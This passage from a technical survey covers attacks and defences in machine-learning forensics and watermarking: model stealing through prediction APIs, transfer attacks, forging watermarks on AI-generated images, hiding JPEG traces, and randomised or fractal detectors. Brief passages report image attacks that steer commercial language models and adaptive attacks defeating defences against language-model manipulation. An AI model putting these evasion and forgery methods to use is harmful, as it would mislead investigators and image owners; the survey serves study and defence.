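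Online services later made copying much easier by returning confidences as well as answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a common linear classifier that returns a confidence p:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. With d features, d + 1 queries are usually enough to find them all. Suppose a model with one feature returns 0.5 for x = 1 and 0.881 for x = 2. The log-odds are 0 and 2, so w = 2 and β = −2. The same kind of calculation recovers a face template from match scores.

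| Service | Model | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census data | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit data | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey data | 4,013 | 2,088 |

In each case, the copy agreed with the original on every input that Tramèr and colleagues tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. Decision trees required a different attack, which used the confidence values to tell one branch from another. When a service returned only its answers, without confidence values, attacks based partly on Lowd and Meek's method still produced copies that agreed on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

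Exact copying is harder with a deep network but sometimes possible. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 weights almost exactly, with about three million queries. They used bisection to find the inputs at which individual units switched on. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20.

Unlike a recovered watermark, a copied classifier lets the attacker avoid paying for queries and may reveal something about the people in the training data.

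### Surrogates and transferability

An attacker can evade a classifier using only a rough copy of it. In their 2013 tests on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues trained surrogate detectors on sets of files a fifth the size of the original training set. Attacks on these surrogates also got past the real detectors, which were support vector machines, sometimes after as few as five changes. The researchers could also steer the attack towards files that resembled known harmless ones. Without this, the attack could end up in regions where the surrogate had no training data and there was little reason to expect its output to match the real detector's.

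According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), an attacker may do better with a surrogate of a different type from the target if its score changes more smoothly, because it gives a clearer direction to follow. The attacker can then test the results on the real detector. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate is fooled may stop too early, because the real detector may change its answer at a different point. In its experiments with surrogates, *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) therefore modified every sample 15 times.

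Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one deep network often fooled others, even some trained on entirely different images, though less reliably. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change aligned with one network's weights is also roughly aligned with another's. If each model is a weighted sum, this means the cosine between their weight vectors is well above zero.

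Watermark patterns don't have this weakness. If two owners choose their patterns at random, the cosine between the patterns will almost certainly be close to zero, so an attack on one watermark won't transfer to the other. Training a surrogate on ordinary photographs doesn't help either, so the attacker needs marked images or access to the detector.

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues combined a surrogate with queries to attack a network hosted by the company MetaMind. They had the network label 150 handwritten digits and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then changed each digit in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output, had the network label the new images, and trained the surrogate again. After 6,400 queries, the surrogate recognised only about 81% of test digits, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made with it. The changes to the images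 were large, at up to 30% of the brightness range. In a second study that year, 800 queries were enough to make adversarial examples that models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of the time, respectively.

Transfer is harder if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that attacks on large image-recognition networks almost never transferred with the chosen label unless the attacker optimised them against several networks at once. Later attacks made targeted transfer more reliable. In 2025 Li and colleagues used several openly available image encoders to alter pictures so that commercial models would describe content the attacker had chosen instead. They reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

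### When attacks on forensic networks fail to transfer

In their 2018 survey, Barni and colleagues wrote that an attacker's own copy of an older machine-learning detector was often a poor substitute for the original, because those detectors were sensitive to differences in training data. They expected attacks on deep networks to transfer more reliably, as they had in image recognition.

The evidence from forensics was soon less favourable to attackers. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) tested attacks on networks that detect image manipulation. In some tests, the attacker's network and the investigator's differed only in their training data, while in others they also had different architectures. Most attacks did not transfer to the investigator's network. Zhao and Stamm (2020) found that attacks could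 fail to transfer even between networks with the same architecture and training data, if one network only detected whether an image was edited and the other identified the type of edit.

One possible reason is that editing leaves many faint traces, and two networks may rely on different ones. The attacks may also have stopped too soon. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) pushed images further past the first network's decision boundary, which improved transfer considerably but distorted the images more. *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network* (2021) trained a generator to hide editing traces from several networks at once, so that it could also fool networks not used in its training. The RAID pictures show that the same strategy works on detectors of AI-generated images.

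Investigators can make attacks harder to transfer by having the detector use a secret, random selection of features. An attacker who knows all the possible features, but not which ones the detector uses, has to attack a surrogate that uses all of them. Chen and colleagues showed that this made support vector machines much harder to attack, with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In 2020 Barni and colleagues tried the same approach on features taken from deep networks. It reduced transfer there too, but in some cases retraining the detector alone stopped the attack, which makes it harder to tell how much of the protection came from the secret selection.

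### Forging marks on AI-generated images

A forged watermark can make a company seem responsible for a picture that its image generator never produced. Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) warn in *WMCopier* that forgers could damage a company's reputation and legal standing by putting its watermark on illicit images.

WMCopier trains a diffusion model on watermarked images, and the model learns to reproduce whatever they have in common, including the watermark. The attacker then takes an unmarked image a few steps back towards noise and lets the model regenerate it, which adds the watermark and leaves the image largely intact. A final optimisation balances the strength of the watermark against image quality. The attack has the same purpose as averaging, but a diffusion model can also learn a watermark that varies from image to image, which a plain average would blur.

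Other attacks need only one marked image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes two that target watermarks in a generator's starting noise. In the reprompting attack, the forger uses a surrogate generator to work backwards from a marked image to its starting noise, then uses that noise with a new prompt to generate a different image with the same mark. The imprint-forgery attack instead transfers the mark to an existing image.

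*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that also needs only one marked image, but targets watermarks added to finished pictures. The attacker trains a surrogate model to judge whether an image looks watermarked, using artificial patterns instead of real watermarks, then adjusts the marked image until the surrogate rates it as clean. The difference between the two versions is an estimate of the watermark, which the attacker can add to another picture. Kutter and colleagues did much the same in 2000, using a noise filter to estimate the watermark.

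## Detecting the attack and the game that follows

A forger who plants a sensor fingerprint in a photograph, or fills the gaps that JPEG compression left in it, adds noise that a genuine photograph wouldn't contain. An investigator who knows about the attack can look for that noise.

### Hiding JPEG compression, 2010 to 2021

Stamm and Liu's attack spreads out an image's coefficients so they no longer cluster at multiples of the compression step. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, exposed the attack by compressing the suspect image again at different quality settings and measuring how noisy each result was.

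In the earlier example with a step of 5, the attack spreads the coefficients at 5 over the values from 3 to 7. Compressing the image again with a step of 5 rounds them all back to 5, and the noise disappears. With a step of 3, the values 3 and 4 become 3 while 5, 6 and 7 become 6, so much of the noise remains. An attacked image therefore becomes unusually smooth when it is compressed again at its original quality setting. The method detected 97% of forged images and gave a good estimate of the original setting.

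Two years later, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013), in *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, reported a detector that worked regardless of the JPEG's step sizes. Its average accuracy was 93%, or above 99% excluding nearly lossless images. Those images use very small steps, so the attack has few gaps to fill and adds little noise.

In 2011, Lai and Böhme noticed that the attack can't estimate the original distribution of coefficients at frequencies where compression has rounded them all to zero. They built a detector for this flaw, repaired the attack, and then built a second detector that caught the repaired version. *End-to-End Anti-Forensics Network of Single and Double JPEG Detection* (Kim, Ahn and Lee, 2021) describes how the second detector works. The detector crops four pixels from the image in each direction, which moves the grid of 8 × 8 blocks, and compares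 the variance of the high frequencies before and after. In a photograph that was never a JPEG, the position of the grid should make little difference to that variance.

If an attacker reduces the noise, the compression becomes detectable again. In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011), Valenzise and colleagues tested a version of the attack adjusted to what the eye can see, and it did not completely hide the forgery. They concluded that attacks of this kind are bound to leave traces.

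Attackers responded by targeting the new detectors too. In *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* (2013), Fan, Wang and colleagues smoothed the edges between blocks by reducing differences between neighbouring pixels, then adjusted the image further until it passed the cropping test. Their next attack, in *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* (2014), defeated the existing detectors of both JPEG compression and attempts to hide it. It did less damage to the picture but was very slow, according to Kim and colleagues.

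Singh and Singh (2019) returned to detecting the noise, counting pairs of values instead of single ones. Kim and colleagues then trained a neural network to hide the traces in one pass. Its training objective penalises block edges, unnatural histograms and the difference measured by the cropping test, which was invented to expose the attack.

The high detection rates reported in 2011 and 2013 therefore apply only to the attacks of that time. Valenzise and colleagues may still be right that every attack leaves some trace, but a trace is useful only if an investigator can find it.

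### The triangle test

The fingerprint-copy attack has a similar weakness. Goljan and colleagues imagine that Eve uses it to plant the fingerprint of Alice's camera in an incriminating picture. Eve estimates the fingerprint from published photographs she stole. Her estimate contains a little of the random noise from each one, so her forgery has more in common with each stolen photograph than two pictures from the same camera should have.

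Alice can use this to defend herself:

1. Take new photographs with the camera and estimate its fingerprint. Fifteen pictures of an evenly lit surface were enough.
2. Measure how strongly this fingerprint correlates with the noise in the suspected forgery, and with the noise in one of her published photographs.
3. Use these two correlations to predict how strongly the two pictures should correlate with each other if they share only the fingerprint.
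4. Measure the actual correlation. If it is much higher than predicted, Eve probably used that photograph.

The fingerprint and the two pictures are the corners of the triangle. The prediction in step 3 is

c = μ · a · b / q²

where a and b are the correlations from step 2, q is the quality of Alice's fingerprint estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ corrects for the content of the two pictures. If a and b are both 0.1, q is 0.8 and μ is 1, the pictures should have a correlation of about 0.016. To learn how far such predictions usually miss, Alice runs the test on photographs that Eve can't have used. Goljan and colleagues had 669 of these.

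If Alice no longer has the stolen photographs, she can apply the same test to two forgeries. Eve probably planted the same estimate in both, so they share its leftover noise as well. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rates for six forged images were:

| Photographs Eve used | Test with a stolen photograph | Test with a second forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
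| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

The more photographs Eve averages, the less noise each one contributes. But the middle column gives the chance of identifying a single stolen photograph, and Alice may have many. If she has all 100 and the test identifies only 20% of them, she still finds 20, whereas a set of 100 innocent photographs would produce a false alarm only about one time in ten. For one forgery made from 100 photographs, Goljan and colleagues pooled the test results from 40 candidates, about half of them stolen, which raised the detection rate from 48% to 99%.

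Alice can use the test only if she has her camera and either some of the stolen photographs or at least two forgeries. If Eve borrowed the camera, took her own pictures, deleted them and made only one forgery, Alice has nothing to compare it with. In *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the forgery's noise level and needs no candidate photographs.

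Goljan and colleagues tried to make Alice's task hard, but their Eve did nothing to evade the triangle test itself. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to evade it. The attack plants the fingerprint block by block, using a random part of the stolen collection, which breaks up the noise that the forgery shares with any one photograph.

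Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues (2018), in *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification*, note that such attacks generally worked only against the single-photograph test. Their own attack also greatly reduced the accuracy of the pooled test.

### Retraining on attacked images

An investigator who uses machine learning can train a detector to recognize an attack without working out what traces it leaves. They run the attack on a set of images, add the results to the training data and retrain the detector. Barni and colleagues call the retrained detector adversary-aware. The method works if the detector's features can separate attacked images from untouched ones, and researchers have used it to detect double JPEG compression and other editing that a forger has tried to hide. But the new training images come from attacks on the old detector, and an attacker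 who knows about the retraining will attack the new one.

Adversarial training of deep networks starts from the same idea but repeats the attack as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training, using the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In 2018 Madry and colleagues wrote the general problem as

minimise over w: average of [ maximum of loss(f_w(x + t), y) over all t with |tᵢ| ≤ ε ]

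where w stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label of image x, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against the current network. The outer minimum is the defender's choice of weights, made in the knowledge that the attacker will respond. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with an attack that takes many small steps.

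Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show how much the choice of training attack matters. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, a network trained on single-step attacks classified 95.1% of single-step adversarial examples correctly, but none of those made in many steps. The network had learned to resist one attack, like a forensic detector retrained on a fixed set of forgeries. Training on many-step attacks raised accuracy against them to 45.8%, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

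Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on the same test in 2024, with larger networks and much more training data, some of it synthetic. They predicted that more computing power would bring slow progress towards a ceiling of about 90%. From a small experiment, they estimated that people would also level off at about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly matched their labels.

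This ceiling would be much lower in forensics. A change of 8 grey levels in every pixel gives a PSNR of about 30 dB. A photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat after such a change, but the change is far larger than attacks on forensic detectors need, since their PSNR is often above 50 dB. A forger allowed to change each pixel by 8 grey levels could replace most of the faint statistics that a detector relies on, and training can't recover that evidence once it has been removed.

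### The source-identification game

Barni and Tondi's *The Source Identification Game* (2013) used game theory to get away from the cycle of attacks and countermeasures, and addressed how much distortion an attacker needs before no detector can win. Their *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014) gave a simple answer.

The game has two players, an analyst and an attacker. A genuine source X produces symbols, such as pixel brightnesses, with known probabilities P_X. Another source Y, perhaps an editing program, produces them with different probabilities P_Y. Each symbol is independent of the others.

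- The analyst decides which sequences of n symbols to accept as coming from X. The decision may depend only on how often each symbol occurs, and the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence must be at most 2^(−λn), where λ is a number fixed in advance.
- The attacker takes a sequence from Y and may change it, as long as the average distortion per symbol is no more than a limit L.
- The payoff is the probability that the analyst accepts the attacked sequence. The attacker wants to raise it and the analyst wants to lower it, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

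The analyst's best test measures how far the observed frequencies P are from those of the genuine source, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖P_X) = Σ P(a) · log₂(P(a) / P_X(a))

where the sum runs over the symbols a. Böhme and Kirchner's standard of reliability uses the same kind of sum, but over whole images. The analyst accepts the sequence if

D(P‖P_X) < λ − k · log₂(n + 1) / n

where k is the number of different symbols. The attacker's best response is the permitted change that makes the divergence as small as possible.

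For long sequences, this test is the analyst's dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the attacker does. An attacker who works this out knows which test to expect, and neither player gains by changing strategy.

Take a source with two symbols, 0 and 1. Genuine sequences contain 60% ones and edited sequences 50%. The analyst looks at 1,000 symbols and accepts a false alarm rate of at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, so λ is 0.03. The threshold is then 0.03 − 2 × log₂(1,001)/1,000, or about 0.0101. A typical edited sequence has 500 ones and a divergence of

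0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0295

so the analyst rejects it. The attacker should change zeros to ones and never the reverse. With 541 ones the divergence is 0.0103, still slightly too high, and with 542 it is 0.0100, so changing 42 symbols is enough.

A longer sequence helps the analyst, who can lower the threshold and still have fewer false alarms. With 100,000 symbols and λ = 0.001, the attacker must change about 8.5% of them instead of 4.2%. With still longer sequences, the average share rises towards a limit of 10%, the difference between the two sources. An attacker allowed to change 10% of the symbols can match the genuine frequencies, so the analyst can't reliably tell the sources apart, however much data there is. Barni and Tondi call the 10% limit the security margin.

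Random errors are much less effective. If noise flips each symbol with a probability of 10%, about as many ones become zeros as the reverse, so the edited sequence still has about 500 ones. As with the correlation watermark, the same amount of change defeats the analyst only when an attacker chooses it.

With more than two symbols, the security margin is the earth mover's distance between P_Y and P_X. If each set of probabilities is a row of piles of earth, this distance is the least total effort needed to turn one row into the other, counting both the amount of earth moved and the effort of moving each unit. The earlier attack on brightness histograms solved the same problem by sorting the pixels. Its 12-pixel example needed a total squared change of 6, so the security margin for two sources with those frequencies is 0.5 per pixel. If the attacker may distort the image that much, detectors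 that use only the histogram can't reliably tell the two sources apart.

### Hiding deleted video frames

In Stamm, Lin and Liu's 2012 game, a forger has to balance two kinds of evidence. A compressed video stores most frames as predictions from other frames plus a correction for the prediction error. Deleting some frames shifts the rest into different groups, which causes regular spikes in the error. The forger can hide the spikes by using inaccurate motion vectors (the numbers that describe how parts of the picture move between frames) to make the other predictions worse. But an investigator can recalculate the motion vectors and notice that the stored ones are inaccurate.

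The forger chooses how strongly to hide the spikes. The investigator has a limited number of false alarms to spend and divides them between the detector for deleted frames and the detector for bad motion vectors. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of catching the forger is:

| Strength of the attack | Most false alarms allowed for deletion | Even split | Most allowed for motion vectors |
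|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Strong | 40% | 60% | 85% |

The forger does best with medium strength when the investigator splits the false alarms evenly, and an even split is also the investigator's best response to medium strength. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can improve on 55% by changing only their own choice.

In the real game both choices are continuous. Stamm and colleagues found that, at equilibrium, the forger would probably escape if the investigator could accept a total false alarm rate of at most 10%, and would probably be caught if the investigator could accept 15% or more. A court would hardly accept a test with either rate as proof on its own, so the result favours the forger.

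This game is closer to practice than the source-identification game because it uses real detectors and their measured error rates. It is also narrower, because the forger can change the strength of one attack but can't invent another. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) argue that an earlier forensic game doesn't fully describe the contest because it fixes the attacker's strategy in this way.

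### What the games leave out

In the source-identification game, the analyst may look only at how often each symbol occurs. This restriction doesn't weaken the analyst if the symbols are independent. If an attacker changes 100 zeros chosen at random, the changes leave no pattern in the order of the symbols, so the analyst would learn nothing more by studying it. But each pixel in an image resembles its neighbours, and detectors like Singh and Singh's use this resemblance. The security margin calculated from a histogram can therefore understate how well the analyst can do.

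The analyst's test doesn't depend on the distortion limit L or on P_Y, so an analyst who knows neither would still choose the same test, but wouldn't know whether it would succeed. Deciding what L should measure is harder. A forger cares whether anyone will notice the damage, and neither average squared error nor the largest change to any pixel captures this well. Barni and Tondi solve the game for both measures.

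No one knows the exact probabilities for genuine photographs. In the version of the game with training data, both players have only a sample from the genuine source. Barni and Tondi proved that this favours the attacker at a given false alarm requirement, but their 2014 paper shows that the security margin stays the same if the sample grows in proportion to the sequence under test. In practice an attacker might also tamper with the analyst's training data, and later versions of the game allow for this.

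The basic game also assumes that nobody interferes with genuine images, but someone might want to make an authentic photograph look fake, for instance to discredit evidence against them. *Detection Games with a Fully Active Attacker* (Tondi, Barni and Merhav) therefore lets the attacker alter sequences from both sources. *Threat models and games for adversarial multimedia forensics* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) argues that investigations and trials need different games, because an investigator uses forensic analysis to decide where to look next, while in court someone has to defend the result against an opponent.

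### Testing a defence against attackers who know about it

No one has found a dominant strategy for defending deep networks, so researchers have to test each defence by attacking it. An attack designed for an undefended network is a weak test, so researchers are now expected to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Most looked for statistical differences between normal and attacked images, much as forensic researchers had looked for traces of hidden JPEG compression. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten, mainly by changing the attack's objective so that it had to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Fan and colleagues had done much the same to the cropping test four years earlier.

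By 2020 many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not very effectively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them, although the original papers had attempted such tests. No single attack worked against every defence, so the attacker had to consider why each defence might work and where it was weakest. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar result for twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, while most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

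The rule assumes that the attacker moves last, which is reasonable for a deployed classifier that anyone can study. In forensics, though, the investigator can sometimes move last. Once a forger has published a picture, they can't improve it, but investigators can keep a copy and examine it years later. Someone who used Stamm and Liu's attack in 2010 might have fooled every detector of the time, then been caught in 2011 by an investigator who compressed the file again.

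## Defences that hide, randomise or watch the decision boundary

A watermark detector in a video recorder has to give its result at once, whereas an investigator can return to a suspicious photograph years later. Because the recorder's owner can study the detector's results, designers have tried to make them less useful to an attacker by adding randomness, making the decision boundary jagged, or recording the queries.

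### Random answers near the threshold

Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, proposed a way for a public detector to leak orders of magnitude less information. A patent they filed that year with colleagues at Philips, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* (Linnartz, Maes and colleagues, 1998), describes such a detector, which uses two thresholds. It always reports a watermark above the upper threshold, never reports one below the lower threshold, and answers at random in between.

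If the chance of a yes were 50% throughout this zone, an attacker could find its upper edge by slowly damaging a marked image until the first no. The patent therefore makes the probability rise across the zone, for example in a straight line:

P(yes) = (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

where y is the image's score, y₁ the lower threshold and y₂ the upper one. The inventors got the best results from a curve that flattens out at both ends.

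Suppose the correlation detector from the worked example has a zone 100,000 wide, from about 81,000 to 181,000, centred on its old threshold. An attacker can reach the middle of the zone by halving the contrast of a marked image. Changing one pixel by 50 grey levels then changes the chance of a positive result by only 0.05 percentage points. Guessing that pixel's sign with 84% accuracy would therefore take about a million tests, which makes Cox and Linnartz's pixel-by-pixel attack impractical.

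The detector also becomes much less accurate. It finds a watermark in about one in 19,000 unmarked images, up from one in 6.5 million, and misses real watermarks about as often.

The patent describes another weakness of fresh randomness: an attacker can estimate an image's score by submitting the image repeatedly. If 100 submissions get 90 yeses, the chance of a yes is about 90% and the score is about 171,000, give or take 3,000. A sharp threshold would have revealed only that the score was above 131,072. The patent's remedy is to calculate the random number from the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer.

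This doesn't stop the attack that averages random patterns, because that attack never submits the same image twice. Adding or subtracting 50 grey levels at every pixel typically moves the score by 25,600, a quarter of the width of the zone. With such patterns, the attacker needs about 1.1 million queries to get the sign right at 84% of the pixels, compared with 412,000 for a sharp threshold. In this example, the defence makes the attack less than three times as long, but the owner has to accept 350 times as many false alarms.

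### Taking the median of random subsets

In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005), Venkatesan and Jakubowski described a detector that computes the correlation over many random subsets of the watermarked frequency coefficients and uses the median of the results.

They designed it against an attacker who builds an artificial image in which a few coefficients are very large and the rest are zero. The attacker tries every combination of signs for the large coefficients. The combination that matches the watermark gives a high correlation, which reveals the watermark's signs at those positions. If an ordinary detector reports the strength of the watermark, the attacker can work out the signs two or three at a time.

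The experiments used 500 subsets, each with 1.25% of the watermarked coefficients. Ten altered coefficients affect only about 12% of such subsets, so the median hardly moves. To affect more than half of the subsets, an attacker has to alter at least 56 coefficients. The tests on ten images roughly agree with this arithmetic. With ten correct guesses, the average correlation indicated a watermark, but the median stayed near zero. With 32, the median was on the borderline, and complete success took 64 to 128 correct guesses.

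Trying every combination of signs for 32 coefficients takes more than four billion queries. If the detector waits a tenth of a second before each answer, as Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggest, the search takes nearly 14 years.

The median protects the detector from large changes to a few coefficients, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image affects every subset and so shifts the median. El Choubassi and Moulin proposed their own randomised detector, which sacrificed some accuracy, in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006). They then described a general way to replace a randomised detector with an equivalent deterministic one and attack that, in *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009). They concluded that the randomised detector shares the deterministic one's weaknesses.

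*Forgotten Siblings*, by Quiring, Arp and Rieck, explains that such an attack works on a "p-boundary" in place of the real one. One natural choice is the set of signals that the detector accepts with a fixed probability p. For the random zone above, the boundary with p = 50% is the old threshold.

An owner can still slow attacks with little loss in detection performance. In one calculation, El Choubassi and Moulin gave the detector a deliberately inaccurate statistical model of images. The attacker then needed nearly eight times as many measurements to estimate the watermark equally well, while the owner needed a signal only about 6% longer to keep the same bound on detection errors. But an eightfold delay matters little if the attacker can query a detector at home for months.

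### Jagged boundaries

An attacker who finds enough points on a smooth boundary can calculate the rest of it. In *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, Mansour and Tewfik observe that Linnartz and van Dijk's random zone makes the boundary orders of magnitude harder to estimate, but that the work still grows only in proportion to the size of the signal. Mansour and Tewfik therefore propose a boundary that no short formula describes.

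One defence replaces a straight decision boundary with a zigzag, then replaces each segment of the zigzag with a smaller copy, and so on. This produces a fractal curve with no definite slope anywhere, so an attacker can't learn its direction by testing tiny changes. The detector always gives the same answer to the same image.

A fractal in 262,144 dimensions would be unwieldy, so in the practical version the detector splits the pixels into two halves and calculates a correlation for each. Every image becomes a point on a plane, with unmarked images clustered around (0, 0) and marked ones around (1, 1). The secret fractal curve runs between the clusters. If a point falls among the curve's zigzags, the detector draws a line from it to the centre of each cluster and chooses the cluster whose line doesn't cross the curve.

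Larger zigzags in the decision boundary hide the original line better but cause more errors. Mansour and Tewfik found that small zigzags had little effect on accuracy, though the owner may have to embed some watermarks more strongly.

Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues write in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* that an attacker can easily overcome a fractal boundary by using its envelope, the smoother outline that encloses the zigzags. This works on the practical version because the curve still separates low correlations from high ones, so a change much larger than the zigzags reveals which way the watermark lies. An attacker who averages many such changes can treat the zigzags as noise.

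### Broken Arrows and the second BOWS contest

The second BOWS contest ran from July 2007 to April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd ed*. Its watermark, described in *Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008), combined several defences. The designers reported a false alarm rate below three in a million and a PSNR of 43 dB.

The detector uses secret patterns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers, then measures the angle between this list and each of a set of secret directions. It finds a watermark if any of these angles is small enough, so the accepted images form several cones. To mark an image, the owner picks the nearest cone and moves the image as far inside it as the permitted distortion allows. Different images can end up in different cones, which makes it harder to find the watermark by comparing marked images.

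Furon and Bas also added small indents, which they called snake traps, to the boundary. They designed these to stop attacks that wander at random through the accepted region, such as the growing noise that Craver and colleagues had used to measure a detector's threshold.

Attackers got past these precautions by studying marked images. The watermark proved very robust in the first part of the contest, but in the later parts contestants could examine many images marked with the same key. According to *Better security levels for broken arrows* (2010), this exposed flaws that ruled out using the scheme to give each customer a different mark. *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) presents two ways to estimate the key. An indented boundary gives no protection against an attacker who has the key, because they no longer need to explore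 the boundary.

Quiring and colleagues later attacked Broken Arrows with a surrogate model, a small neural network trained on 40,000 images of 96 × 96 pixels, half of them marked with one key. They used its gradient to alter 250 other marked images, and the real detector no longer found the watermark in any of them. The altered images had an average PSNR of 39.4 dB compared with the unmarked originals, lower than skilled contestants had achieved by hand. But the attackers needed to know only that the watermark was in the high frequencies. They also needed unmarked versions of the training images, which a pirate may not have.

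Broken Arrows still compares well with newer watermarks against attackers who have a detector but no such collection. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared it with two recent neural watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark. They embedded all three in 200 photographs at a PSNR of 42 dB and set the false alarm rate to one in a million. Attackers with full access could remove the neural watermarks at a PSNR close to 60 dB, which is a very small change to the image. The best possible attack on Broken Arrows, by an attacker who had the key, removed every watermark only at around 40 dB, about as much distortion as embedding the watermark caused.

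An attacker with 2,000 yes-or-no queries also had to distort the Broken Arrows images much more, by nearly 15 dB, to succeed every time. Gesny and Giboulot say that the neural detectors have "blind spots" where small changes defeat them, and that the design of Broken Arrows rules these out. Their comparison uses plain cones, so this result seems to come from the cones' simple, well-understood shape rather than from the snake traps.

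### Obfuscated gradients

Deep learning researchers used similar methods to make the decision boundary hard to follow. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were meant to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: the slope of the network's score, which attackers usually follow, was missing, random or misleading. Adversarial examples still existed close to the original inputs, and they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

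Some of these defences process the image in steps that have no useful slope. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. The attacker runs the real compression to get the network's output, but calculates the slope as if the compression had left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original. Following the envelope of a fractal boundary is similar, since it also replaces a jagged function with a smooth one of the same overall shape.

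Other defences resize or crop each image at random before classifying it. The attacker averages the slope over many random choices and follows the average, much as a watermark attacker averages a randomised detector's answers.

Athalye and colleagues, however, could inspect the whole network and calculate gradients directly, whereas the fractal curve and the random zone were meant for sealed detectors that output only yes or no. Watermark designers could also keep the shape of the boundary secret, which wasn't an option for anyone claiming that a defence could withstand full access.

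### Randomness with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing also relies on random noise, but it doesn't need to keep anything from the attacker. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the classifier adds strong random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies get that label, where p is more than half. They proved that no change with a Euclidean length below

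R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the average below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 97.7% it is 2, so the guarantee covers changes up to 2σ long.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. An attacker can average as many answers as they like to estimate the probabilities more precisely, but the guarantee holds even if they know them exactly.

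With noise of 128 grey levels per pixel, the correlation detector's score for a marked image has a standard deviation of 65,536. The threshold is two standard deviations below the average score, so the detector still detects the watermark 97.7% of the time, and the formula gives an R of 256. A change of that size, spread evenly over 262,144 pixels, is half a grey level per pixel, which is exactly the change an attacker makes to remove the watermark by subtracting half of W. Smoothing does not move a flat boundary, so the guarantee is as strong as it can be, but the detector is no harder to attack.

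Smoothing does move a deep network's boundary, because it averages out narrow regions where the network gives a wrong answer, but the gain is modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of test images against changes up to 0.5 in length, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The same smoothed network classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a length of 0.5 is about a third of a grey level per value, or a PSNR of 57.8 dB. Many of the attacks on watermarks and forensic detectors change an image more than that.

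### Watching for an attack

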